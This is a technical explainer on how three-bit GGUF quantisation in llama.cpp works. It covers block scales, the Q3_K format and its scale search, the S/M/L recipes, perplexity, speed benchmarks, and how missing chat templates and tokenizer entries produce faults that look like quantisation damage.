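# Three-bit GGUF models in llama.cpp: how low-bit quantisation changes a language model's quality and behaviour

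## What quantisation is and who runs quantised models

Quantisation rounds a trained language model's numbers to a small set of values, so that each number takes fewer bits to store. People do it mainly to run a model on a computer that could not otherwise hold it. Developers usually release a model at 16 bits per number. A three-bit file, including the extra data that the rounding needs, is roughly a fifth to a quarter of that size. Much of this work uses the program llama.cpp and the GGUF file format. The rounding is permanent, and the quantised model does not behave exactly like the original. How much its behaviour changes at three bits, and in what ways, depends on the model, the rounding method and the task.

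### Weights, tokens and instruction tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and evaluates the function again, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 evaluations.

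The function's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what it computes. They are stored in rectangular arrays called tensors. A mid-sized model has hundreds of tensors, and a single one might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million weights.

Training usually has two broad stages. In the first, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is awkward to talk to. In the second, called instruction tuning, the developer trains it further on requests paired with good replies. Most of the behaviour users expect from a chat assistant comes from this stage, including declining some requests. Developers often add "Instruct" to the names of models trained this way. The facts and conversational behaviour a model learns are stored in the same weights, all of which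 are rounded together during quantisation.

### Why memory is the constraint

A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. Many laptops and graphics cards can't spare 16 GB of memory, but most can fit 4 GB. Real file sizes are close to these estimates. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) quantised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta. The 16-bit file was 14.96 GiB (about 16 GB), and the three-bit files were 73% to 77% smaller, or roughly 3.7 to 4.3 GB.

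Bit width can determine whether a larger model runs at all. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a publisher of quantised models, covers a model with 35 billion weights. Excluding a lookup table that can stay on disk, the 8-bit version needs 40.5 GB of memory, the 4-bit versions 20.5 to 24.7 GB and the 3-bit versions 17.2 to 19.4 GB. The program also needs memory for working data, which grows with the length of the conversation. A small three-bit file with a short conversation is therefore about the most that will fit on an 18 GB machine, and Unsloth recommends starting with that combination.

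Size also affects speed. To produce one token, the processor has to fetch most of the weights from memory, and on ordinary hardware the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. If memory delivers 100 GB per second, a 16 GB model can produce at most about six tokens per second and a 4 GB model about 25. The actual gain is usually smaller, because the processor must also unpack the compressed weights, and some formats take more work to unpack than others. Mixture-of-experts models fetch less because they use only a fraction of their weights for any one token (3 billion of the 35 billion in the Qwen4 model), but the computer still has to keep the rest available.

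### Rounding with one scale per block

Three bits can distinguish eight values, so a three-bit weight is really a code, say a whole number from −4 to 3. To turn codes back into usable weights, the file also stores a scale *s*, the distance between neighbouring values. The quantiser divides each weight *w* by *s* and rounds to the nearest allowed integer *q*. When the model runs, the program multiplies back:

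$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

A block is a short run of weights that share one scale. In a block containing 0.12, −0.31, 0.07, 0.22 and −0.40, the largest weight in magnitude is −0.40. Matching it to the code −4 makes the scale 0.10. The other four weights are then rounded to multiples of 0.10, and none changes by more than 0.03. If the fifth weight were −1.60 instead, the scale would have to be 0.40. The same four weights would then be rounded to multiples of 0.40, so 0.12 and 0.07 would become 0, −0.31 would become −0.40, and 0.22 would become 0.40.

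| Original weight | Stored value when the fifth weight is −0.40 | Stored value when the fifth weight is −1.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

One large weight in the same block has caused two of the other weights to round to zero and another to nearly double, though their original values are unchanged.

Quantisers work in blocks to limit the effect of outliers. If a tensor of 17 million weights had a single scale, the largest weight would set the step size for all the others, but with a scale for every 32 weights, an outlier affects at most 31 others. Kurt points out that smaller blocks often improve quality at the same nominal bit width for this reason. However, a 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit to each, so such a "four-bit" type uses 4.5 bits per weight. The three-bit types save space by grouping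 blocks into super-blocks and compressing the scales as well.

Some types store a second number for each block, an offset, so that the range of values can start at the block's minimum instead of being centred on zero. This helps when the weights in a block are mostly positive or mostly negative, but storing the offset takes a few more bits.

### What one bit fewer costs

Each bit removed halves the number of available values, so the gaps between them roughly double. For a block whose weights run from −*a* to *a*, with *b* bits per weight, the step is approximately

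$$\Delta \approx \frac{2a}{2^b - 1}$$

The usual approximation treats the rounding error as equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, where Δ is the step size. The mean squared error is then Δ²/12, so doubling the step quadruples the error. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step, but the increase is slightly larger at low bit widths. Going from four bits to three replaces 15 gaps with 7, so the step grows by a factor of 2.14 and the squared error by about 4.6.

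Kurt names three conditions under which the approximation fails, and all of them matter at three bits. The first is clipping, which happens when a quantiser chooses a finer scale that leaves the largest weight outside the range it can represent. That weight's error can then be much larger than half a step, while the finer scale reduces the rounding error in neighbouring weights.

Heavy tails, where most weights are tiny and a few are very large, are another problem. If the fifth weight in the example block were −8.0, the step would become 2. The formula predicts a mean squared error of 0.33 for the other four weights, but the true figure is 0.04, because all four round to zero and each error is only as large as the weight itself. Although the error is lower than predicted, the information in those four weights is lost.

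Finally, the same rounding error does more harm in a weight whose inputs tend to be large, because the weight multiplies its input. Two files with the same average rounding error can therefore perform quite differently, and a quantiser that takes account of typical inputs can preserve more of the model's quality without using more bits.

### Perplexity

Rounding error describes the weights. To find out what happened to the model's predictions, the most common measurement is perplexity. The tester takes a fixed text of *N* tokens and records, at each position, the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

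$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as for a model choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time. If quantisation cuts only the last probability, from 1/8 to 1/64, perplexity rises to 8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Kurt measured 7.32 for the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way and are tested on the same text with the same settings.

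Perplexity can hide changes in a model's predictions because gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. In the toy example, a quantised file that gave all three tokens a probability of 1/4 would also have a perplexity of exactly 4, although two of its three predictions had changed. Perplexity also does not measure how the remaining probability is spread over the tokens that did not come next, and one of those may be the token the model would have chosen.

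### Rounding after training, and training for rounding

Nearly all GGUF files come from post-training quantisation, which rounds the stored weights of a finished 16-bit model without further training. The intermediate values that the model computes while running mostly stay at higher precision. In llama.cpp, basic quantisation takes a single command that names the input file, the output file and the quantisation type, which is a large part of why so many people do it.

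The alternative is quantisation-aware training (QAT), which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can settle at values that still work once rounded. This takes training hardware and suitable data, so the model's developer usually does it. Unsloth, for example, lists a collection of such models for Google's Gemma 4, named "Gemma 4 QAT". A user can infer little from a good result with a QAT model about how the same bit width will affect a model that was rounded only after training.

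### Who makes the files and who runs them

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023. In his original notes, quoted by Willison (2026) in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, he said that his goal was to run a model at 4 bits on a MacBook and that he had no idea whether the program worked correctly. In February 2026 his company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models. Many people now use llama.cpp without knowing it. Its engine powers the popular local programs Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, according to Sun (2026) in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*.

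Hugging Face hosted 176,000 public GGUF models in May 2026, according to its chief executive (Delangue, 2026). He reported that about 9,200 were added each month in March and April, up from about 5,100 a month over the winter. By October, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) had counted more than 200,000 in *Saying, Not Knowing*.

Model developers make few of the quantised versions themselves. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own mid-year figures, lists 28,531 GGUF conversions of models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen itself had published 54 of them, or fewer than one in five hundred. Volunteers and small companies made nearly all the others. Unsloth, which publishes quantised versions and versions ready for further training, is the third-largest source of derivative models on the site, according to the same Hugging Face report, as quoted by Constellation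 Research. Users can also get models from registries such as Ollama, which runs a curated library from which they can download a model with one short command. Hugging Face (2026) concluded in March that such intermediaries "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

Usage is harder to count than files. Singh and colleagues found more than 81 million downloads of a single Llama 3.2 entry in Ollama's library, but downloads don't show how many people use a model, and Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) cites an internet-wide scan that found 155,423 running copies of Ollama. The scan counted only copies that anyone on the internet could reach, which excludes the typical laptop behind a home router, so the true total must be much higher.

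Three-bit files are probably a minority, though none of these figures separates them from the rest. Ollama's default download is a four-bit build for the Llama 3.2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models that Singh and colleagues checked, so users have to request a three-bit build. They most likely do so because the four-bit build would not fit on their machine.

That user is running a build the developer probably never tested. Developers normally publish benchmark scores in a document called a model card, but the scores are usually for the original model. Singh and colleagues knew of no standard model card that also reports scores for the quantised builds. Patodiya also found no record of a functional test on the registry pages or in the file metadata she examined. She then ran 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming problems. Most worked, but seven solved almost nothing, although versions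 of the same models at higher precision passed. All seven were two-bit or three-bit builds of models with four billion weights or fewer.

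## The GGUF file and the llama.cpp program

Meta publishes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Kurt tested, as a folder of files called a checkpoint. A few large files hold the weights, and small text files describe the model's dimensions, its tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens) and the required conversation format. llama.cpp can't run this folder directly. One command converts it to a single GGUF file, a second rounds the weights, and a third loads the result and generates replies to prompts.

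### Converting and quantising

The conversion script comes with llama.cpp:

```
python convert_hf_to_gguf.py Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct --outfile llama-f16.gguf --outtype f16
```

The conversion script reads the whole folder and writes one file, still at 16 bits per weight. It also gives each tensor a standard name, reorders the rows of some tensors, and copies in the tokenizer and the chat template. If the script leaves something out, every build made from the file will also lack it, whatever its bit width.

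The rounding happens in the second command:

```
./llama-quantize llama-f16.gguf llama-Q3_K_M.gguf Q3_K_M
```

This command reads the 16-bit file and writes a smaller one. Kurt made all 13 of his builds this way, changing only the type name at the end. The program goes through the tensors one at a time, choosing a type for each according to the named recipe and rounding its weights. It also copies the descriptive data to the new file. It leaves some small tensors at higher precision because rounding them would save almost no space. An optional `--imatrix` argument supplies activation statistics to guide the rounding.

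### Inside the file

A GGUF file contains a header, metadata, a list of tensors and the tensor data, always in that order. The header is 24 bytes long and contains the letters "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The project behind ggml, the mathematical library that llama.cpp runs on, publishes the specification for the format, which is now at version 3.

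Each metadata entry is a name with a value. A Q3_K_M build of the Llama model would include these:

| Metadata entry | What it records | Value in this build |
|---|---|---|
| `general.architecture` | the model's design | `llama` |
| `llama.block_count` | how many processing blocks the model has | 32 |
| `llama.embedding_length` | how many numbers represent one token inside the model | 4,096 |
| `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` | the vocabulary | 128,256 tokens |
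| `tokenizer.chat_template` | the conversation layout | a short template program |
| `general.file_type` | the recipe | 12, meaning "mostly Q3_K_M" |

llama.cpp needs the architecture entry because the file contains the model's numbers but no instructions for combining them. The specification mentions storing the computation itself only as a future extension. For now, llama.cpp needs its own code for each architecture, so older copies of the program can't run newer kinds of model. For example, version 1.1.1 added support for the Qwen4 35B-A3B model on 4 December 2026, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026).

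The tensor list follows the metadata and gives each tensor's name, dimensions, type and position. The names follow the model's structure. `token_embd` turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, which then pass through the 32 blocks in turn. Each block has attention tensors, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward tensors, which process each token's numbers separately. For example, `blk.0.attn_q` is an attention tensor in the first block, and `blk.31.ffn_down` is a feed-forward tensor in the last. A final tensor, `output`, produces the scores for the next token.

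Each tensor has its own type, and the specification assigns each type a number (11 for Q3_K, 12 for Q4_K, 18 and 21 for two of the IQ3 types). Q3_K_M has no number because it is a recipe for mixing types. The same recipe name can cover different mixtures. Patodiya found a Q2_K build of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini in Ollama's library with 32 attention tensors stored as Q2_K, where the current llama.cpp recipe uses Q3_K. The file name doesn't show such differences, so knowing exactly what a build contains requires checking its tensor list.

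A GGUF file records fairly little about how it was quantised. If any tensor is quantised, the metadata must give the version of the quantisation format, and it may also name the person who made the build. The specification has no standard entry for an importance matrix, but llama.cpp adds its own entries when someone supplies one. Patodiya took the absence of these entries as a sign that a build was made without a matrix. She checked this in five cases by making her own builds without one, and they matched all the tensors in the published files, though for Phi-3.5 only once she had used the older mixture.

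The rest of the file holds the weights. Every tensor starts at a multiple of 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another interval, and zeros fill any gap. A 4,096 by 4,096 tensor takes up about 7.2 MB when stored as Q3_K, compared with 33.6 MB at 16 bits.

### Who maintains the program

Gerganov's team, now at Hugging Face, still maintains llama.cpp and ggml, with many outside contributors. The team released version 1.0.0 of both on 13 November. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), llama.cpp then supported more than 150 variants of model design, and the team promised to change the major version number whenever an update breaks compatibility with programs built on either library. That promise covers software interfaces and does not guarantee that next year's Q3_K_M recipe will produce the same file as this year's.

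The team may soon have a new owner, because Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face. The purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). llama.cpp also runs on hardware from Nvidia's competitors, and Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that developers would not need Nvidia hardware to build on Hugging Face's platform. llama.cpp is no longer the only major program that runs GGUF files. Sun announced in September that Hugging Face's widely used Python library, transformers, can run them too.

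### Loading the model and formatting a prompt

The third command starts the model:

```
./llama-server -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf -c 8192
```

llama.cpp reads the GGUF file without changing it, reserves memory for a conversation of up to 8,192 tokens, and serves a chat page that the user can open in a browser.

llama.cpp usually loads the weights by memory mapping. The operating system makes the file's contents available as if they were already in memory, and fetches each part from disk when the program first needs it. This works because the weights sit in the file in the same packed form that the program computes with, at positions the processor can read efficiently. Restarting the program is often quick, since the operating system keeps recently read parts in spare memory. If the build is bigger than the available memory, the system has to keep discarding parts and reading them again, and generation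 slows to the speed of the disk. On a machine with a graphics card, llama.cpp copies some or all of the tensors to the card's own memory.

When the user types a question, the program first puts it into the format the model saw during instruction tuning, where special tokens mark the beginning and end of each speaker's turn. The chat template adds these markers around the question, then adds the one that opens the assistant's turn. The tokenizer converts the resulting text to token numbers.

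The model then processes the prompt in large batches of tokens. After that, it generates the reply one token at a time until it produces the token that marks the end of a turn or reaches a length limit.

### Calculating with three-bit weights

Almost all of the work in those steps consists of multiplying weights by activations, the intermediate numbers that flow through the model. llama.cpp doesn't expand the whole model back to 16 bits first, which would cancel the memory saving. It can unpack a small group of weights, use them and discard the unpacked copy. Or it can multiply the packed codes directly. For the direct method it briefly rounds the activations as well, usually to eight bits. If a block of weights has scale *s* and codes *q*, and the matching activations have scale *t* and codes *p*, then

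$$\sum_i w_i x_i \approx s\,t \sum_i q_i\,p_i$$

The sum on the right uses only small whole numbers, which processors multiply very quickly, and the two scales come in once at the end. (Q3_K has an extra level of scales, but the principle is the same.)

Rounding activations to eight bits also adds a small error. With codes from −127 to 127, rounding changes an activation by at most about 0.4% of the largest one in its block. In the simple three-bit scheme with codes from −4 to 3, a weight can change by 12.5% of the largest one in its block, even without clipping. Most of the loss of quality in a three-bit build should therefore come from quantising the weights.

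### The cache has its own precision

Attention needs information about every earlier token. To avoid recomputing it, llama.cpp caches two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every block. By default, it stores each of these numbers in 16 bits, even when the weights have only three.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the key-value cache takes 128 KiB per token, or 1 GiB for 8,192 tokens. At 32,768 tokens it needs 4 GiB, slightly more than the Q3_K_M weights. Users short of memory can add `--cache-type-k q8_0 --cache-type-v q8_0` to the command, which roughly halves the cache by rounding its values to eight bits.

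This is a second source of error, and the model file does not record it. Two people can run the same build with different cache settings and get different answers. Kurt cites earlier research on reasoning models in which the conclusions depended on whether the weights, the activations or the cache had lost precision. A fair comparison between a three-bit build and its original therefore has to use the same cache setting for both.

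### Speed on a processor

Kurt measured how fast the 16-bit original (F16) and his 13 builds processed a 512-token prompt and generated 128 new tokens on a server with two Intel Xeon processors, 96 cores and no graphics card. Generation speed rose from 2.83 tokens per second at F16 to 9.91 at Q3_K_S, a factor of about three and a half, while prompt processing slowed from 79.6 tokens per second to 57.4.

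Memory traffic can explain both changes. Reading weights from memory limits the speed of generation, so a smaller file makes it faster. Prompt processing uses each weight it reads for many tokens at once, so most of the time goes to arithmetic. Unpacking three-bit codes adds to that work and saves little reading time.

The builds in between don't follow file size at all neatly:

| Type | File size (GiB) | Prompt tokens per second | Generated tokens per second |
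|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 15.0 | 79.6 | 2.83 |
| Q8_0 | 7.9 | 71.4 | 5.03 |
| Q6_K | 6.1 | 59.8 | 6.33 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.3 | 58.2 | 6.85 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.6 | 87.7 | 5.12 |
| Q4_0 | 4.3 | 97.4 | 4.36 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.0 | 58.3 | 7.93 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.7 | 68.9 | 6.52 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.4 | 57.4 | 9.91 |

Q3_K_M is smaller than Q3_K_L but generated tokens more slowly. Q4_0 processed prompts faster than any other type but generated tokens more slowly than any other quantised type, even Q8_0, which is nearly twice its size. These gaps are much larger than the variation Kurt reports for each measurement. He suggests that prompt speeds differ because the types use different calculation routines and read memory in different patterns.

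The server may be part of the explanation. Generating 2.83 tokens per second from a 16 GB file means reading about 45 GB of weights per second, far less than the memory of a machine like this can supply. Something else probably limited the speed, perhaps the traffic between the server's two processors. I expect the types to rank differently on a laptop or a graphics card.

 A user choosing a type for speed should time it on the machine that will run it.

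In most conversations, the three-bit build's faster generation more than makes up for its slower prompt processing. At Kurt's speeds, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply take about 52 seconds at F16 and 22 seconds at Q3_K_S. The three-bit build would take longer than F16 only if the prompt were more than about 50 times as long as the reply, as when someone asks for a one-line answer about a long document.

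### Faults that look like quantisation damage

A three-bit build may give poor answers because of a fault outside its weights. In March 2026 Gerganov described a long chain of components between a user's request and the result, many of them fragile and written by different people. He told users of local coding tools that what they see is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way along that chain" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

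A missing chat template is one such fault. The GGUF specification doesn't require a template. Patodiya tested two builds of deepseek-coder-6.7B, a programming model, that a volunteer had uploaded in 2023 with no template. Ollama used a generic layout instead, which didn't match the model's training. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, the Q3_K_M build solved 16 and the Q4_K_M build solved 18. Most of their answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and in a smaller test 28 of 30 answers continued into invented turns of conversation.

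When Patodiya supplied the correct template without changing the weights, the scores rose to 98 and 101. The wrong layout had lowered each build's score by more than 80 problems, while the three-bit and four-bit builds differed by only three. Someone who tested only the three-bit file, without the correct template, could easily have blamed the low score on rounding.

Tokenizer faults are harder to spot. Many tokenizers first cut text into pieces by a fixed rule, the pre-tokenizer, and then build tokens within each piece. The rule varies between models, particularly in how it treats spaces, digits and punctuation. GGUF files converted before a llama.cpp fix in 2024 don't record which rule to use, so the program falls back on a default that its maintainers described as wrong "in almost all cases". The model then receives text split into tokens differently from the text it was trained on. Patodiya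 found that 26 of the 305 Ollama builds she tested still lacked this entry two years after the fix.

Twelve of the 26 were builds of the smaller deepseek-coder-1.3B, and each solved only 1 to 6 of 15 easy problems. The default rule changed 6% to 8% of the tokens in their prompts, mostly those for indentation and spacing, which matter in Python. About 59% of their answers weren't valid code. The 16-bit build also failed, so quantisation can't be the main cause. The missing entry is a plausible cause, but the other 14 builds, from deepseek-coder-6.7B and starcoder2-15B, also lacked it and worked. Patodiya didn't explain the failure.

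## How Q3_K stores a weight in about three and a half bits

Q3_K is the tensor type that holds most of the weights in Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L builds. Iwan Kawrakow, a llama.cpp contributor, added it in June 2023 as part of the k-quants, a family of types from two to six bits. He wrote Q3_K first and Q2_K last, according to the commit notes in *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, the pull request (a proposed code change) that introduced the family. He had to relax an automatic test because the rounding error of the two- and three-bit types exceeded its limit of 0.002.

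A three-bit type laid out like the older Q4_0, with one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, would use 3.5 bits per weight. Q3_K has twice as many scales, one for every 16 weights, but takes slightly less space because it stores each scale in six bits.

### Inside one super-block

Each row of a Q3_K tensor is a series of super-blocks, and each super-block covers 256 consecutive weights in 16 sub-blocks of 16. Every weight has a code from −4 to 3, every sub-block has a six-bit scale, and one 16-bit scale applies to the whole super-block.

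| Part | Number | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 256 | 3 | 768 |
| Sub-block scales | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| Super-block scale | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Whole super-block | | | 880 |

Dividing 880 bits by 256 weights gives 3.4375 bits per weight, which matches the figure in the header file where llama.cpp first defined the type. The two levels of scales take up 0.44 bits per weight. A separate 16-bit scale for each sub-block would have taken up one bit per weight.

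To recover a weight, llama.cpp multiplies three numbers:

$$\hat{w} = d\,(S - 32)\,q$$

Here *d* is the super-block's scale, *S* is the sub-block's stored scale (a whole number from 0 to 63) and *q* is the weight's code. Subtracting 32 from *S* gives a range from −32 to 31, so a sub-block's scale can be negative.

Negative scales are useful because the codes have four steps below zero and only three above. llama.cpp uses the negative codes for the largest weight in the sub-block. If that weight is 0.40, for example, a scale of −0.10 and a code of −4 reproduce it exactly.

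Q3_K has no offset, whereas Q4_K stores one for each of its blocks. If all 16 weights in a sub-block are positive, only the codes from −4 to 0 are useful, and the other three of the eight are wasted.

### Splitting the codes into bytes

Three-bit codes don't fit evenly into eight-bit bytes. llama.cpp therefore adds 4 to each code, which makes it a number from 0 to 7, and stores the lowest two bits separately from the highest. Four two-bit pieces fill one byte, and so do eight single bits. If the low bits make the number *ℓ* and the high bit is *h*, the code is

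$$q = \ell + 4h - 4$$

A code of −3, for example, becomes 1, or 001 in binary. The low bits are 01 and the high bit is 0. A code of 2 becomes 6, or 110, with low bits 10 and high bit 1.

The low bits take 64 bytes and the high bits 32. Weights that share a byte are 32 positions apart, so a processor that handles 32 bytes at once can extract 32 neighbouring codes with the same few operations. llama.cpp also splits the six-bit scales, storing their lower four bits in eight bytes and their upper two bits in another four.

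Reassembling the pieces takes time. On Kawrakow's graphics card, the first version of Q3_K generated tokens about 50% more slowly than Q4_0, although it had less data to read. He narrowed the gap to 10% by rewriting the routine, and wrote in llama.cpp's commit notes that the pattern of memory access seemed to matter more than the amount of calculation.

Whether Q3_K_S runs faster than Q4_K_S depends on the machine. llama.cpp's *quantize* manual lists 69.8 generated tokens per second for a Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.1-8B and 76.7 for the larger Q4_K_S. On Kurt's CPU-only server, Q3_K_S was more than twice as fast as Q4_K_S.

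### Finding a good scale

Dividing a sub-block's largest weight by −4 gives a scale that reproduces that weight exactly but may leave large errors in the other 15. llama.cpp starts from this scale and searches for one that reduces the total error, counting errors in some weights more heavily than in others.

Write *m* for the importance of a weight. For a given set of codes, the weighted squared error is

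$$E(s) = \sum_i m_i\,(w_i - s\,q_i)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives the best scale:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i q_i}{\sum_i m_i q_i^2}$$

With that scale, the remaining error is

$$E_{\min} = \sum_i m_i w_i^2 - \frac{\left(\sum_i m_i w_i q_i\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i q_i^2}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the codes, so llama.cpp compares two sets of codes by computing only the fraction in the second term and keeping the set that gives the larger fraction.

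The best scale and the best codes depend on each other. llama.cpp handles this problem in one of two ways, depending on whether the person making the build supplies an importance matrix, a file of statistics taken from sample text.

Without an importance matrix, llama.cpp uses each weight's square as its importance. It rounds the weights using the starting scale, then goes through them one at a time. For each weight, it calculates the scale that fits the other 15, rounds the weight again with it, and keeps the new code if the fraction grows. It makes at most five passes and stops early if a pass changes nothing. Finally, it calculates the best scale for the final codes.

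llama.cpp does this re-rounding in only some sub-blocks. Before trying a new code, it checks that the sum of *mwq* over the other weights is positive. When the largest weight is positive, the starting scale is negative, so every nonzero code has the opposite sign to its weight and the sum can't be positive. llama.cpp then skips the re-rounding and only refits the scale. If the largest weight is positive as often as it is negative, this affects about half of all sub-blocks. It looks like an oversight, though probably a minor one, because a later step rounds every weight again.

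With an importance matrix, llama.cpp tries 19 starting scales, dividing the largest weight by −3.1, −3.2 and so on up to −4.9. For each scale, it rounds all 16 weights and refits the scale, then it keeps the best of the 19 results. It doesn't revisit the weights one by one. A weight's importance now comes mainly from the sample text, with some extra importance for larger weights.

### A sub-block with an outlier

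A sub-block has 16 weights, but the arithmetic is the same for five, such as 0.12, −0.31, 0.07, 0.22 and −0.50. The last weight is nearly three times the average size of the others. Dividing it by −4 gives a starting scale of 0.125. Dividing each weight by that scale and rounding to the nearest integer gives the codes 1, −2, 1, 2 and −4.

Without an importance matrix, refitting barely changes anything. Squaring the weights gives the outlier 60% of the total importance. The best scale for these codes is 0.127, and the refitting passes change none of the codes.

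The other method can do better here. If all five weights are equally important, a slightly finer starting scale changes the code for −0.31 from −2 to −3, and refitting then gives a scale of 0.115.

| Original weight | Starting scale (0.125) | Refitted, importance = square of weight (0.127) | Best of 19 starts, equal importance (0.115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| −0.31 | −0.250 | −0.254 | −0.345 |
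| 0.07 | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| 0.22 | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| −0.50 | −0.500 | −0.507 | −0.459 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.00755 | 0.00763 | 0.00497 |

The search lets the outlier shrink to −0.459 so that the other four weights fit more closely, which reduces the plain squared error by about a third. The refit without a matrix makes the plain error slightly worse, because it minimises a weighted error in which the outlier counts most. Protecting the outlier may still be the right choice if it usually multiplies large activations, which depends on the model's inputs.

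### Compressing the scales and rounding again

llama.cpp then rounds the 16 sub-block scales too. Without an importance matrix, it divides the largest by −32 to get the super-block's scale, and rounds the others to whole multiples of that scale. With a matrix, it searches for the super-block's scale as before, again trying 19 starting points.

Suppose the super-block's scale is −0.005. The example's sub-block scale of 0.1148 (shown above as 0.115) is closest to −23 times the super-block's scale, which is 0.115. The file stores −23 + 32, or 9. To recover the second weight, llama.cpp calculates −0.005 × (9 − 32) × (−3), or −0.345.

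This second rounding causes the largest relative errors in sub-blocks of small weights. If a sub-block's scale is an eighth of the largest in the super-block, its multiple is about 4, and rounding that to a whole number can change the scale by up to an eighth. If the scale is less than a sixty-fourth of the largest, the multiple rounds to zero, and all 16 weights are read back as zero. So although an outlier mainly affects its own sub-block, a very large one can also damage others in the same super-block.

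llama.cpp then makes a final pass over all 256 weights, dividing each by its sub-block's scale as actually stored, and rounding to the nearest code from −4 to 3. Those are the codes in the file. The earlier codes served only to find the scales, except in a sub-block whose scale has become zero, where the codes no longer matter.

### What the small, medium and large recipes change

The suffixes S, M and L don't refer to different versions of Q3_K. All three recipes use the same 110-byte super-block. They differ in which tensors get a type with more bits, and llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, the source file that chooses a type for each tensor, contains the rules. For Llama-3.1-8B they give this result:

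| Tensors | Share of weights | Q3_K_S | Q3_K_M | Q3_K_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `output` | 6.5% | Q6_K | Q6_K | Q6_K |
| `ffn_down` | 23.4% | Q3_K | Q4_K; Q5_K in the first two blocks | Q5_K |
| `attn_output` | 6.7% | Q3_K | Q4_K | Q5_K |
| `attn_v` | 1.7% | Q3_K | Q4_K; Q5_K in the first two blocks | Q5_K |
| `ffn_gate` and `ffn_up` | 46.8% | Q3_K | Q3_K | Q3_K |
| `attn_q` and `attn_k` | 8.4% | Q3_K | Q3_K | Q3_K |
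| `token_embd` | 6.5% | Q3_K | Q3_K | Q3_K |

Only about 62% of the weights in a Q3_K_M or Q3_K_L build have three-bit codes, compared with 93% in Q3_K_S. The `--pure` option turns off the mixture of types when making a build, so every quantised tensor has the same type.

Comments in the source file describe `attn_v` and similar tensors as more sensitive to quantisation. `attn_v` produces the information that attention carries over from earlier tokens, while `attn_q` and `attn_k` only determine how much weight each earlier token receives. `attn_output` and `ffn_down` are the last steps of the attention and feed-forward parts of a block, and their results go straight into the numbers passed to the next block. Errors in these tensors, or in the final `output` tensor, affect the model's predictions fairly directly, which is probably why these tensors benefit from extra bits.

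The choices seem to rest mainly on experiments. In *explanation of the choice behind selective quantization + IQ quant grid*, a discussion among llama.cpp users, one person who modifies the rules for his own builds calls them "a bunch of empirical heuristics". The exception for the first two blocks came from such an experiment. *Quantization improvements for k_quants* (Kawrakow, 2023) reports that raising `attn_v` and `ffn_down` in those blocks from Q4_K to Q5_K lowered the perplexity of a Q3_K_M build of Llama 2 7B from 6.137 to 6.039. The file grew by only half a percent, from 3.057 to 3.071 GiB. A similar change to Q3_K_S lowered perplexity less, from 6.258 to 6.213, and isn't in the current recipe.

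Moving from the small variant (Q3_K_S) to the medium (Q3_K_M) seems to improve quality more than moving from the medium to the large (Q3_K_L). For Llama 2 70B, Kawrakow measured perplexity 10.2% above the original model's with Q3_K_S, 4.7% with Q3_K_M and 3.8% with Q3_K_L. The first step added 3.1 GiB to the file and the second added 2.8 GiB.

Some rules apply only to particular models. In Llama 2 70B, groups of eight attention heads share the same `attn_v` weights, so the tensor is an eighth of the size of `attn_q`. Extra bits there barely increase the model's size, so llama.cpp uses Q5_K for `attn_v` in 70B models of this kind, even under the small recipe.

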